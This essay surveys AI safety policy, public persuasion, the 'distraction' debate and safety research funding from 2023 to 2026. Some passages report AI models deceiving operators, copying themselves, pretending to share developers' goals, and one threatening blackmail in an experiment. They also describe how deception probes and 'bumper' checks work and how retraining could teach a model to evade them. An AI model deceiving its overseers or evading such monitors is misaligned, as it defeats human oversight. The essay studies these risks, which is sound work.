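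Sunak had used an emergency to argue for more research. Brent Mittelstadt called Sunak's view of the evidence "overly bleak" in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023). Researchers had spent years explaining how AI works and mapping its social and ethical risks. Sunak's reasoning makes more sense for systems nobody has built than for existing tools such as hiring software.

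Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union took part in the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models but does not mention extinction. It affirms the "necessity and urgency" of addressing fairness, privacy and bias, but calls understanding the risks of the most advanced AI "especially urgent". The countries promised to share evidence, develop policies and meet again, but accepted no binding limits.

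Vice President Kamala Harris challenged the summit's priorities while attending. Wang recounts that Harris asked whether it was not "existential" for a woman when an abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake photographs. The US president had just signed an executive order that treated issues from civil rights and jobs to biological weapons as matters of safety. The United States also announced its own AI safety institute that week.

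According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a smaller group of ten countries, the European Union and ten AI companies made a more practical agreement to work together on testing new models before and after release. China was not part of it. Sunak turned his taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, whose first milestone was to have its tests ready for the next generation of models, some of them due in 2024, so the companies' release dates set the government's research deadline.

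### Why governments chose testing

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) called ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment" and said the institute's mission was to minimise surprise from rapid advances in AI. The institute would begin with four kinds of test.

| Area | What the testers look for |
|---|---|
| Dual-use capabilities | Whether a model could help someone to carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical or biological weapon |
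| Societal impacts | Biased answers, manipulation, loss of privacy, damage to democracy |
| Safety and security | Ways to get around a model's safeguards |
| Loss of control | Whether a model can deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt when people try to intervene |

Testing suited a government that wanted to act quickly. Researchers could start on existing models without a theory of superintelligence, and get results in months. Parliament did not need to pass a law, since the companies had promised access. Governments also had an advantage over private testers, because some of the knowledge needed to judge a weapons risk is secret. Ministers did not have to decide who was right about extinction, because a model that helps people make weapons is a problem either way.

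The AI Safety Institute started work quickly. By February 2024 it had two dozen researchers and reported that it had begun testing models before their release (AI Safety Institute, 2024).

The same features limited what testing could achieve. The founding paper said that tests might miss some of what a system can do, or fail to show that its safeguards work. The institute would not certify any model as safe and had no say over releases. If it found something alarming, it could tell the company and the government, but the company would decide what to do next.

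Despite the rush, the government also planned years ahead. It promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. The institute (AISI) put the figure at £66 million a year. It also planned exploratory research on subjects that companies neglected. The emergency had produced a fairly durable institution, which replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in 2025.

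### Did the warnings move the public?

The Center for AI Safety cited a 2023 poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future. People may agree with a pollster but still care more about something else. In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* reported a test of different messages on 1,063 people. Warnings about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise them, and warnings about existential risk did worst in every demographic group.

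The paper suggests that this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and see no connection between extinction and their own lives. It recommends campaigning on everyday worries to create political demand for rules that would also reduce larger risks.

The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, co-wrote the paper. It had no obvious reason to want the extinction message to do badly, which makes the result more believable, although it does have a different strategy to offer. The test measured reactions to messages, and people who respond well to a message don't always write to a politician.

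Some evidence points the other way. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk and two-sided discussion at Harvard. The median estimate of existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. People who knew least about the subject changed their minds most, and afterwards 96% of respondents agreed that the risk should be a global priority. But an audience whose median estimate starts at 50% is hardly typical, and most people will never attend an event like this.

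Campaigners have since tried to reach more of the public through video creators people already watch. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes a 2026 gathering in Berkeley for creators who had spent eight weeks on a fellowship, with 60% of their output on AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 such media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. The videos made by ControlAI, a British campaign group, got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026. One video it paid a YouTube creator to make got 1.6 million views, and an episode of the popular science show *SciShow* that it sponsored got 1.8 million.

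Those figures show that the campaigners bought an audience, but not whether anyone agreed with them. Hank Green, who made the *SciShow* episode, said he leaned towards thinking the idea that AI would kill us was silly. Another creator, Drew Spartz, made a video about an experiment in which a chatbot threatened blackmail, and it flopped. After he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from the same research paper, the video reached 10 million views. Talk of extinction may attract clicks without persuading many people to join a campaign.

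Judging by signatures, the movement has grown. By 2026 the Future of Life Institute had 134,015 signatures on a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, more than four times as many as on the pause letter. It had also gained support from labour unions, a conservative think tank, Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders for a shared list of policy priorities, such as keeping humans in charge and holding AI companies accountable. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that these allies don't necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears, so their support fits the advice to campaign on more ordinary ones.

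Some people think the campaign has had a downside. Merve Hickok, who runs a group that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, told the newspaper that money from both AI safety donors and their opponents in the industry had polarised the field. She said politicians now treated AI safety as something to embrace or resist, just when AI's effects on civil rights needed more of their attention.

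## 2020 to 2025: did concern about extinction draw effort from present harms?

Hickok's complaint is one form of the distraction claim, which is that attention to existential risk takes attention or money away from present harms. Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo published an early version in *Nature* in 2016, seven years before the letters of 2023. Specialists interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought stories about superintelligence were important but might distract people from more pressing issues.

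After the pause letter and the extinction statement, the standard reply was that concern about extinction drew effort from present harms. A *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, ended by calling for "[s]erious discussion about actual risks". Joy Buolamwini, who co-wrote Gender Shades, said that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones shifted resources and lawmakers' attention. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, agreed, which is awkward for critics who think talk of extinction serves large technology companies such as Meta.

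### What has to be true

The distraction claim needs three premises:

1. Attention is limited, so people and institutions can't take on a new worry without neglecting something else.
2. What they neglect is present harm from AI, because the two concerns compete for the same share of attention.
3. Money follows attention.

In the magazine *Noema* in 2023, Blake Richards and three co-authors argued that attention is limited, which few people would dispute, and that people copy one another in what they attend to. But they feared that concern about extinction from AI would crowd out climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, not biased software. If headlines about extinction displace those subjects, or other news unrelated to AI, researchers who study discrimination by software lose nothing, and they might even gain if readers become more interested in AI generally.

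*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, gives a reason to expect direct competition. It objects to the arithmetic behind longtermism, in which a 1% chance of saving a trillion future people is worth 10 billion lives on average. That is more than everyone now alive, so by this arithmetic no present harm could ever come first. The paper concludes that "one framework is designed to override the other". This is a fair criticism of anyone who reasons this way, but it has less force against people who expect dangerous AI within a few decades and want to prevent it to protect people already alive.

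Loi and colleagues offer weaker evidence about money. They cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety, and a fellow it placed in 2022 with Senator Martin Heinrich, who was later one of the four senators who led the US Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that safety donors had money and access, but not that anyone else had less, and the paper gives no figure for spending on present harms.

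*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* gives a different version of the claim, in which talk of extinction distracts by creating hype and investment, letting executives dominate policy debates, and turning public discussion and new laws towards the future. The paper answers that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. It also points out that in 2024 California's governor signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes but vetoed the one about catastrophic risk.

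One of its seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. The paper also relies on the absence of evidence for some of these effects, although few people had looked for any. It does identify one real trade-off: removing prejudice from training data makes sense to someone worried about bias, but may look useless to someone worried about AI escaping human control.

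### Headlines for 10,800 people

The best evidence about public opinion comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 3,000 people in the United States and Britain in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines, one group only about existential risks, another only about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third only about benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups.

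Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how much it would matter. The table gives the average change among people who had read about existential risks. An asterisk marks a result that stayed statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
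| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made catastrophe seem somewhat more possible, and in February they made immediate harm seem more possible too. The only result that favours the distraction claim is the fall of 0.42 points in May. It looked very unlikely to be chance before correction for multiple tests, but afterwards it narrowly missed the usual cutoff (*P* = 0.051 against 0.05). The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and with that many tests three or four would pass by chance even if the headlines had no effect. The fall did not reappear in June,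 when the sample was larger, and was probably due to chance.

In June, people in every group thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi said that public debate shouldn't be "either-or".

But the distraction claim is about choosing between harms, and people in the experiment rated each harm separately, so someone who became more afraid of extinction could leave every other rating unchanged. A minister with one bill to introduce has to choose. Some versions of the survey also asked people to rank harms and to sign a petition, which is closer to a choice, but the published test of distraction uses only the ratings. Five headlines also can't show the effect of years of news. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is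 right that the findings count against distraction in individual minds but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' agendas. On agendas, it cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance programmes make documented harms less visible.

### Laws, searches and followers

*Examining Popular Arguments* takes much of its evidence about institutions from an analysis published in late 2023, which looked at new policies, Google searches, social media followers, grants and the history of environmentalism. The analyst worked in AI governance and disclosed being closer to the safety community than to the ethics community. The analyst did not intend any of the five kinds of evidence to be conclusive.

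The evidence from policy is mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress introduced bills on workers' rights and deepfakes. At the Bletchley summit, however, three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle current harms. That division of labour is reasonable if the other processes get as much of ministers' time, but nobody measured whether they did.

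The analyst applied a causal model to the search data, assuming that searches for a topic such as algorithmic bias depend on interest in existential risk, interest in AI generally, and other influences. Interest in existential risk depends in turn on interest in AI and its own other influences. If those other influences are independent of one another, a regression can isolate the effect of interest in existential risk on searches for each topic. The analyst ran this regression for 14 topics, people and organisations.

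For ten of the search terms, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for the linguist Emily Bender rose by 0.4 and searches for Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3. The effect was negative for "copyright" (−0.3) and "AI ethics" (−0.1). The analyst discussed copyright as a possible exception, but the result for AI ethics, though small, is more troubling for defenders of the safety community. Searches for AI ethics still rose by one standard deviation after the spring of 2023, so growing interest in AI evidently more than offset any reduction caused by interest in existential risk.

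The assumption of independence is almost certainly false. For example, the quarrel over the pause letter's use of Bender's work would have led people to look up both existential risk and its critics in the same week, without either search causing the other. Searches for Bender in April 2023 may also reflect interest in the quarrel rather than in prejudice in training data. The same may be true of the critics' Twitter followings, which grew faster during and after the spring of 2023.

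Environmentalism is a looser comparison. Campaigners rarely complain that climate change distracts people from air pollution, although air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide. Santosh Harish, who works on air pollution, did not think climate change had been a distraction, because rich countries had mostly brought their air pollution under control before they turned to climate change, and air pollution had remained a concern in poor countries. The order was different for AI, because governments were still working out what to do about biased software when they began hearing fears of extinction.

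### Who writes papers with whom

If researchers had been leaving one subject for the other, their publications might show it. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, is the largest study of the two groups' publications. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept those matching at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. A language model then read the titles and abstracts and discarded papers mainly about something else, leaving 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

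Each paper's score was its number of safety keywords divided by its total number of safety and ethics keywords. A score of 1 counted as pure safety, 0 as pure ethics, and anything in between as mixed, so a paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scored 0.75 and was mixed. There were 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. Roytburg and Miller scored authors the same way and mapped who had written with whom, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

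Their main result is that 83.1% of collaborations joined two people from the same group. They also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and that 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations were with other ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher than both because a collaboration between the groups is counted once in the overall total but lowers the share for each group. Out of 100 collaborations, about 47 would be within safety, 36 within ethics and 17 between the two. The overall share is then (47 + 36)/100 = 83%, and the safety share is 47/(47 + 17) = 73%. If the same people had paired up at random, about half of their collaborations would have stayed within a group, so the separation is real.

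The three percentages fit together exactly if the calculation includes only two kinds of author, yet 51% of the authors with two or more papers were mixed. Roytburg and Miller must have either left these people out or assigned each of them to a side, and either choice would make the gap look wider. Since half the regular authors use both vocabularies, the field doesn't seem very divided.

The keyword lists are also unreliable. The safety list includes "out-of-distribution", "prompt injection", "explainability", "testing" and "validation", which are common terms in machine learning, so a paper on making an image classifier work in fog could count as safety research even if its authors had never thought about extinction. The lists also overlap, with "AI transparency" as a safety term and "transparency" as an ethics term. In a trial on 225 papers the researchers had sorted by hand, the safety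 keywords picked out 41% of the papers they should have ignored, and the ethics keywords 56%. The language model removed most of these mistakes and agreed with human readers more than 90% of the time. But its instructions defined safety as work on making advanced AI robust, reliable and well behaved, so the study compares ethics with a much broader subject than existential risk.

Roytburg and Miller write in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the links between the fields, a second result that has attracted attention. The underlying table is for authors, not papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest paths between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was 86.4%. Nearly all of the concentration therefore arises because a few people in any field have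 many co-authors. The distances between researchers are slightly stronger evidence of a divide. Five or fewer co-authorship links connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. But they connected only 15.0% of pairs within ethics, so a typical ethics researcher was slightly closer to the safety community than to other ethics researchers.

None of this shows that anyone moved from one group to the other. If the two groups are separate, that is weak evidence against the distraction claim, because people who might have studied discrimination would have to change groups to study extinction, and few seem to. A better test would be to track individual authors from year to year and check whether ethics researchers switched after 2022. The conference records contain the data for this, but Roytburg and Miller pooled the years.

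### The same organisations before and after 2023

Grants are a more direct test, because a foundation that loses interest in a subject stops funding it. The analysis from late 2023 compared grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations to three organisations that work on present harms: the Algorithmic Justice League, AI for the People, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Timnit Gebru founded. All three received new funding in 2023.

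Later records extend the comparison by two years. The Ford Foundation's *General Support* entry for DAIR lists a new grant in April 2025, and the MacArthur Foundation's *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute* lists another from the same year. Because the grants run for different periods, it is fairest to compare them by amount per year.

| Funder | Recipient | Year | Amount | Length | Per year |
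|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford Foundation | Algorithmic Justice League | 2021 | $570,000 | 5 years | $114,000 |
| Ford Foundation | Algorithmic Justice League | 2023 | $1,330,000 | 3 years | $443,000 |
| Ford Foundation | Algorithmic Justice League | 2025 | $710,144 | 2 years | $355,000 |
| Ford Foundation | DAIR | 2021 | $1,000,000 | 3 years | $333,000 |
| Ford Foundation | DAIR | 2023 | $1,100,000 | 2 years | $550,000 |
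| Ford Foundation | DAIR | 2025 | $1,250,000 | 1 year 9 months | $714,000 |
| MacArthur Foundation | DAIR | 2021 | $1,000,000 | 2 years | $500,000 |
| MacArthur Foundation | DAIR | 2025 | $800,000 | 1 year 10 months | $436,000 |

Ford's support went up. Its three grants to the Algorithmic Justice League overlapped at the end of 2025, when they totaled about $912,000 a year, eight times the rate of the 2021 grant alone. The older two ended in March and June 2026. The Heising-Simons Foundation also gave the Algorithmic Justice League $400,000 in 2023. MacArthur's annual funding for DAIR fell slightly.

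This is good evidence that the most famous critics of AI did not lose their funding, but we can infer little from it about little-known university groups. Buolamwini and Gebru were also among the best-known opponents of the extinction narrative, so the controversy may have helped them raise money while making it harder for others to do so.

Larger promises followed on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, when the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) reported that ten foundations had committed more than $200 million to AI in the public interest. Ford Foundation's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest* names the ten but gives no period for the spending. It describes the listed projects as "ongoing work", so some of the money may have been committed before the announcement. One of the five aims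 was to use AI to improve people's lives, which isn't research on harm.

In October 2025, the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announced a bigger commitment, from a coalition of ten foundations that would spend $500 million over five years, or about $100 million a year. Each member must make grants in at least one of five areas, which the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* lists as democracy, education, artists, work and personal security. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* includes $3 million for a civics project led by Data & Society and $500,000 to help journalists report on AI. These are sensible things to fund, but few of them resemble the Gender Shades study.

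### Two budgets

Nobody seems to have published a yearly total of funding for AI ethics research, and the closest available figures are far too broad. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation made more than $75 million in AI grants in 2025, according to Devex's *McGovern Foundation’s AI grants prioritize institutions over breakthroughs* (2025), but some of that went to farming advice and disaster relief. An earlier list from the foundation includes $131,667 to detect bark beetles in California's giant sequoias.

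AI safety has better records, though they are still not good. The most detailed is a 2026 dataset of 323 events since 2005, including 79 grants and government programmes worth about $764 million. Of that money, $326 million (43%) went to field-building, such as training, fellowships and institutes. Another $97 million went to evaluations, which test what models can do, nearly all of it in 2024 and 2025. Foundations and strategy, which includes MIRI's kind of mathematics, fell from 67% of events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, but the early period contains only nine events. The compiler also searched recent years more thoroughly, so the event counts partly reflect search effort.

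The next table shows its yearly figures beside what the funders report. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped create Skype, and most of its grants concern existential risk from AI.

| Year | Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Work on present harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $82 million | $19 million | $3.1 million from Ford and MacArthur to the three organisations |
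| 2023 | about $46 million | $42 million | $3.3 million from the same two to the same three; $200 million promised by ten foundations |
| 2024 | $28 million for technical research; $168 million with security and field-building | $24 million | no comparable figure |
| 2025 | $351 million with security and field-building | $35 million | $2.8 million from Ford and MacArthur to two of the three; $500 million promised over five years |

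The two figures for 2024 differ by a factor of six. The smaller comes from the dataset, which drew on the funder's public list of grants and counted only technical research. The larger comes from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* and covers more kinds of work. The figures for 2021 and 2023 come from a separate tally of the funder's donations, so they can't be compared directly with either figure for 2024. But the growth from $168 million to $351 million is measured using a single definition, and Coefficient Giving expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that the listed private funders gave somewhat over $500 million in 2025 and expected to give about $1.8 billion in 2026, with some double counting.

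By 2025, private funding for AI safety was several times the $100 million a year that Humanity AI had promised for causes ranging from elections to artists. In 2023, funding for AI safety and for present harms may have been about equal, depending on how quickly the ten foundations spent their $200 million. Spending on present harms seems to have grown in dollars but shrunk as a share of the total, which gives each side of the argument some support.

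The timing suggests that the money didn't follow public attention. Open Philanthropy gave less in 2023, when extinction was on front pages, than in 2021, when it wasn't. Grants for AI governance rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $10.3 million in 2022, mostly before ChatGPT, and reached $18.4 million in 2023. Coefficient Giving attributed its later growth to progress in AI: models that could write software on their own, rapidly rising revenue at AI companies, and the shorter timelines that resulted. It also expected new donors to enter the field, but did not list public alarm as a reason.

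The number of papers on a subject is also a poor guide to its grant funding. The dataset includes 69 papers on interpretability, the study of how models work inside, in 2021 and 657 in 2025, but only about $1 million in grants specifically for it. Total funding was higher, because companies pay for much of this research and some grants went to groups that work on several subjects. Even so, interpretability research grew with little funding from donors who record their grants.

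### A small share of a large budget

The two fields get most of their private money from different donors. Coefficient Giving's main funders are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who also fund global health and farm animal welfare. Ford and MacArthur are old foundations with a long interest in civil rights. The Arizona Daily Star found a similar pattern among donors to AI in general. Donors who made their fortunes in technology tended to support AI's benefits, while foundations without such money worried more about its dangers. So the money Moskovitz gives to alignment research would probably not have gone to Buolamwini otherwise.

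"Probably not" still allows for a small diversion of money, which would matter because AI safety receives much more funding than work on present harms. If 2% of Coefficient Giving's $351 million for AI safety in 2025 would otherwise have gone to work on present harms, the loss would be about $7 million, more than twice what Ford and MacArthur gave the three organisations in 2023. Publicity about AI risk may also bring new money to this work, and the ten foundations' pledge in the week of Bletchley could be an example. Work on present harms loses funding overall only if the diversion is larger than the new money. Nobody has estimated either amount. Estimating them would require asking donors what they would have funded instead, because surveys of opinions and counts of co-authors cannot measure this.

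Competition between the two kinds of work is most likely in government funding, because one ministry or agency often pays for both. Governments account for about $339 million of the $764 million in the dataset, though much of that is announced budgets, not money spent. The clearest case is the US National Science Foundation, which ran a fairness programme with Amazon and then a $20 million programme on the safety of machine learning systems, to which Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million. Safety did not necessarily replace fairness, because the fairness programme was planned from the start to last three years, and agencies that fund computer science eventually move on from most subjects.

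The analyst who assembled the evidence in 2023 came to think the question was not very important, because attention to extinction is no distraction if advanced AI really might kill everyone, and is unwarranted if the danger is negligible, whatever it displaces. This is mostly right, but it overlooks people who take both extinction and present harms seriously and have to divide a budget between them. Critics also seem to have been wrong about which work AI safety displaces. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* says that total giving grew by more than 50% that year while the AI safety portfolio more than doubled, so AI safety took a larger share of a growing budget. Other causes in the same budget, such as global health, lost share as a result, rather than fairness research, which Coefficient Giving hardly funds.

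## 2024 to 2026: research planned for a short deadline

Open Philanthropy committed about $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024 and soon decided that it should have spent more. (Its public grant list shows only $28 million for that year, but it warned that the list was increasingly incomplete.) In its annual review, it blamed the difficulty of hiring senior staff and disappointment with its earlier safety grants. It also admitted that it had been slow to notice how better models were changing the research. Models were becoming good enough for researchers to test long-standing predictions that advanced AI would try to preserve itself or exploit its supervisors' blind spots.

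The attempt to catch up began early in 2025 with Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which offered roughly $40 million over five months, and more if the applications were good enough. Open Philanthropy expected 2025, like 2024, to bring the most capable AI system in history, and perhaps several in succession, a few weeks or months apart, even if progress only continued at the steady pace of the previous few years. Many researchers and developers expected human-level AI within a decade, so Open Philanthropy wanted to plan for it "right now".

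Frequent model releases don't show how close dangerous models are, because any steadily improving technology produces its most capable version yet every year, as chess computers did in 1985 and chatbots did in 2025. Frequent releases do mean that researchers will soon have new models to study, but the argument for acting immediately depends on the ten-year forecast.

Applicants first had to write only 300 words, and Open Philanthropy aimed to respond within two weeks and decide within about two months. A typical project would last between six months and two years. Open Philanthropy encouraged people who had "barely thought about" these subjects to apply, because it had seen many researchers switch to safety and do well. The pivot penalty suggests that researchers who switch successfully are exceptions, though a new field has few specialists.

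### Twenty-one areas

Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas in five clusters in its call for proposals. It marked its favourites and discouraged applications in a few other areas, for which it would set a high bar.

| Cluster | Areas | Favourites | High bar | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding failures and testing safeguards | 5 | 4 | 0 | Whether standard training removes bad behaviour that researchers have deliberately put into a model |
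| Sophisticated misbehaviour | 5 | 2 | 0 | When a model only pretends to share its developers' goals |
| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | 1 | Using a model's internal signals to catch harmful actions |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 | Estimating the chance of a failure too rare to find by sampling |
| Other approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 | New ways to align superintelligence |

About 15 of the 21 areas consist of experiments on existing language models. Three more involve building small or unusual models, and the rest are theory, conceptual work and "moonshots". None of the six topics on MIRI's 2014 agenda required a model.

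The guide to these areas, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), explains the preference. Its staff thought thorough experiments were usually a more sensible way than mathematics to answer questions about current models. Theorists had to check their claims against real neural networks. Anyone who proposed a more transparent type of language model eventually had to build one at least as capable as Pythia-70m, a very small public model. Research on the nature of agency, the closest thing on the list to agent foundations, had to meet a high standard because it had shown "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability". Open Philanthropy added that it might lack the expertise to recognise a good proposal. Neither reason depends much on how soon AGI arrives.

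Open Philanthropy discussed the deadline in a footnote about basic research, which often takes decades to become useful. It saw three ways such research might still prove useful: AI might take many years to become dangerously superhuman, society might decide to slow down, or AI assistants might do much of the remaining work, as OpenAI's Superalignment team had hoped. It therefore kept some slow research on the list in case one of these happened. One of its eight favourites, the estimation of rare failures, was meant for people with strong theoretical backgrounds.

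### What can be ready in a year

Evaluations are the clearest example of research with a short lead time. Researchers might give a model practice hacking problems and count how many it solves. In 2024 Open Philanthropy spent about $25 million on better tests for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision. By the time it reviewed its work for 2024, the American and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of the tests to judge whether models could help with cyberattacks or with creating pandemics.

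But in the same review, Open Philanthropy noted that new AI systems regularly made benchmarks obsolete soon after their release. Funders therefore have to keep paying for new evaluations, whereas a useful theorem about agents, if anyone finds one, would not need replacing with every new model.

Interpretability contains both quick and slow work. The reliable diagnosis that Amodei hoped for was still years away, but a simpler tool called a probe can be ready in months. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of internal numbers called activations. Researchers collect these lists from cases in which the model was honest and cases in which it was deceptive, and then look for a set of weights *w* that separates the two. For any new list of activations *a*, the probe calculates a score:

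score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ

If the score passes a chosen threshold, the probe raises an alarm. Each probe uses so little compute that a company could run thousands at once, and using them doesn't require anyone to understand why the weights work.

Making a probe reliable enough to use is harder. Suppose an AI agent takes a million actions a day and ten of them are harmful. A probe that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless actions will raise about 1,009 alarms a day, 1,000 of them false. Someone then has to either check those false alarms or raise the threshold and miss more of the harmful actions.

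Within interpretability, Open Philanthropy most favoured work that applied existing methods to realistic tasks. It had found few practical successes, and few cases in which looking inside a model worked better than studying its behaviour. The search for better ways to identify the concepts inside a model stayed on the list, but without a star. A short timeline should lead to this sort of choice, which favours work that researchers can try immediately. A funder might also make the same choice after several years of promising but rarely useful results.

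### Plans with a date in them

Open Philanthropy also offered to fund plans to reduce risk if transformative AI came very soon, and cited one by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research as an example. Hobbhahn thought that by 2027 an AI might be able to replace a top researcher at a leading company. He asked what such a company should do if it believed this and would accept a delay of at most three months.

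He set two minimum goals. The company must stop anyone from stealing the model, and the first AI that greatly speeds up research must not be secretly working against its developers. He then sorted the work on the assumption that nobody would make a major scientific breakthrough in time.

| What Hobbhahn did with it | Work | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Put it first | Keeping models' written reasoning readable; monitoring; evaluations; computer security; using models safely without trusting them | It mostly improves tools that already exist |
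| Continued it at lower priority | Basic research on interpretability and on supervising AI smarter than people | Too risky to depend on within two or three years |
| Left most of it until later | Aligning much more powerful systems | The first capable AI could help with the research |
| Assumed it would not happen | Major treaties; a new basic design for AI | A cautious plan should not need them |

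Computer security is hard to fit into a short deadline. Hobbhahn thought the strictest protections would probably take longer than two or three years, so a company could not have all of them in time. Some would also seem unnecessary until just before the company needed them. A company that always did the quickest work first would never start on these protections, so even a plan for 2027 needs to start some slow work early.

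His assumption about treaties keeps the plan from depending on politicians, but it also leaves out anything that might persuade them to act, so governments have no part in gaining more time.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) set the most famous deadline. It is a story about how AI might develop over the next few years, in which a company automates its programming and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. The company's safety researchers can't tell whether their model is honest, because interpretability isn't advanced enough, so they look for cases in which it breaks its written rules instead. Hobbhahn makes the same substitution for the same reason.

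Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the group wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Detail makes a forecast less likely to be right, but it gives people something specific to plan for. The story's dates were close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the group started writing, so the year in the title was not meant as the latest possible date.

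AI companies planned in a similar way. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's agenda, treats powerful AI as plausible by 2030 and aims for an "anytime" approach, which the company could implement at short notice. Such an approach can't depend on a fifteen-year project that produces results only at the end.

Anthropic described an approach called "bumpers", in which developers surround a model with several checks for misalignment. If a check finds a warning sign, they go back, change the training and try again. The hypothesis was that, on short timelines, a fairly small number of rounds would probably produce a model with no warning signs. But retraining until the warning signs stop could produce either a safe model or one that has become better at evading the checks. More varied checks would reduce this danger. Only a better understanding of the model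 could rule it out, and the approach was proposed because that understanding may come too late.

It is hard to say how much of this research the companies would have skipped if they had expected to have thirty years, because they sell the models they test and customers dislike software that deceives them. A deadline better explains why they did not wait for a theory of why their methods should work.

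### Grants for the case where time is short

By 2026 the funder, now called Coefficient Giving, had made short timelines a category of grantmaking. Its *Navigating Transformative AI* lists support for new projects that would be especially useful if transformative AI came soon, alongside technical research, governance and training. In 2025 Claire Zabel had started a team to work out what to do if transformative AI arrived within a few years. The other teams were still meant to hedge across timelines, a division of effort similar to the one Cotton-Barratt had recommended ten years earlier.

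Coefficient Giving also made decisions faster. It said a typical grant now needed approval from only one person besides the staff member who had investigated it. It approved $10 million for an institute founded by the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety, 12 days after first speaking with him. In August 2026 it committed $352 million to technical safety, security and field-building, slightly more than in all of 2025.

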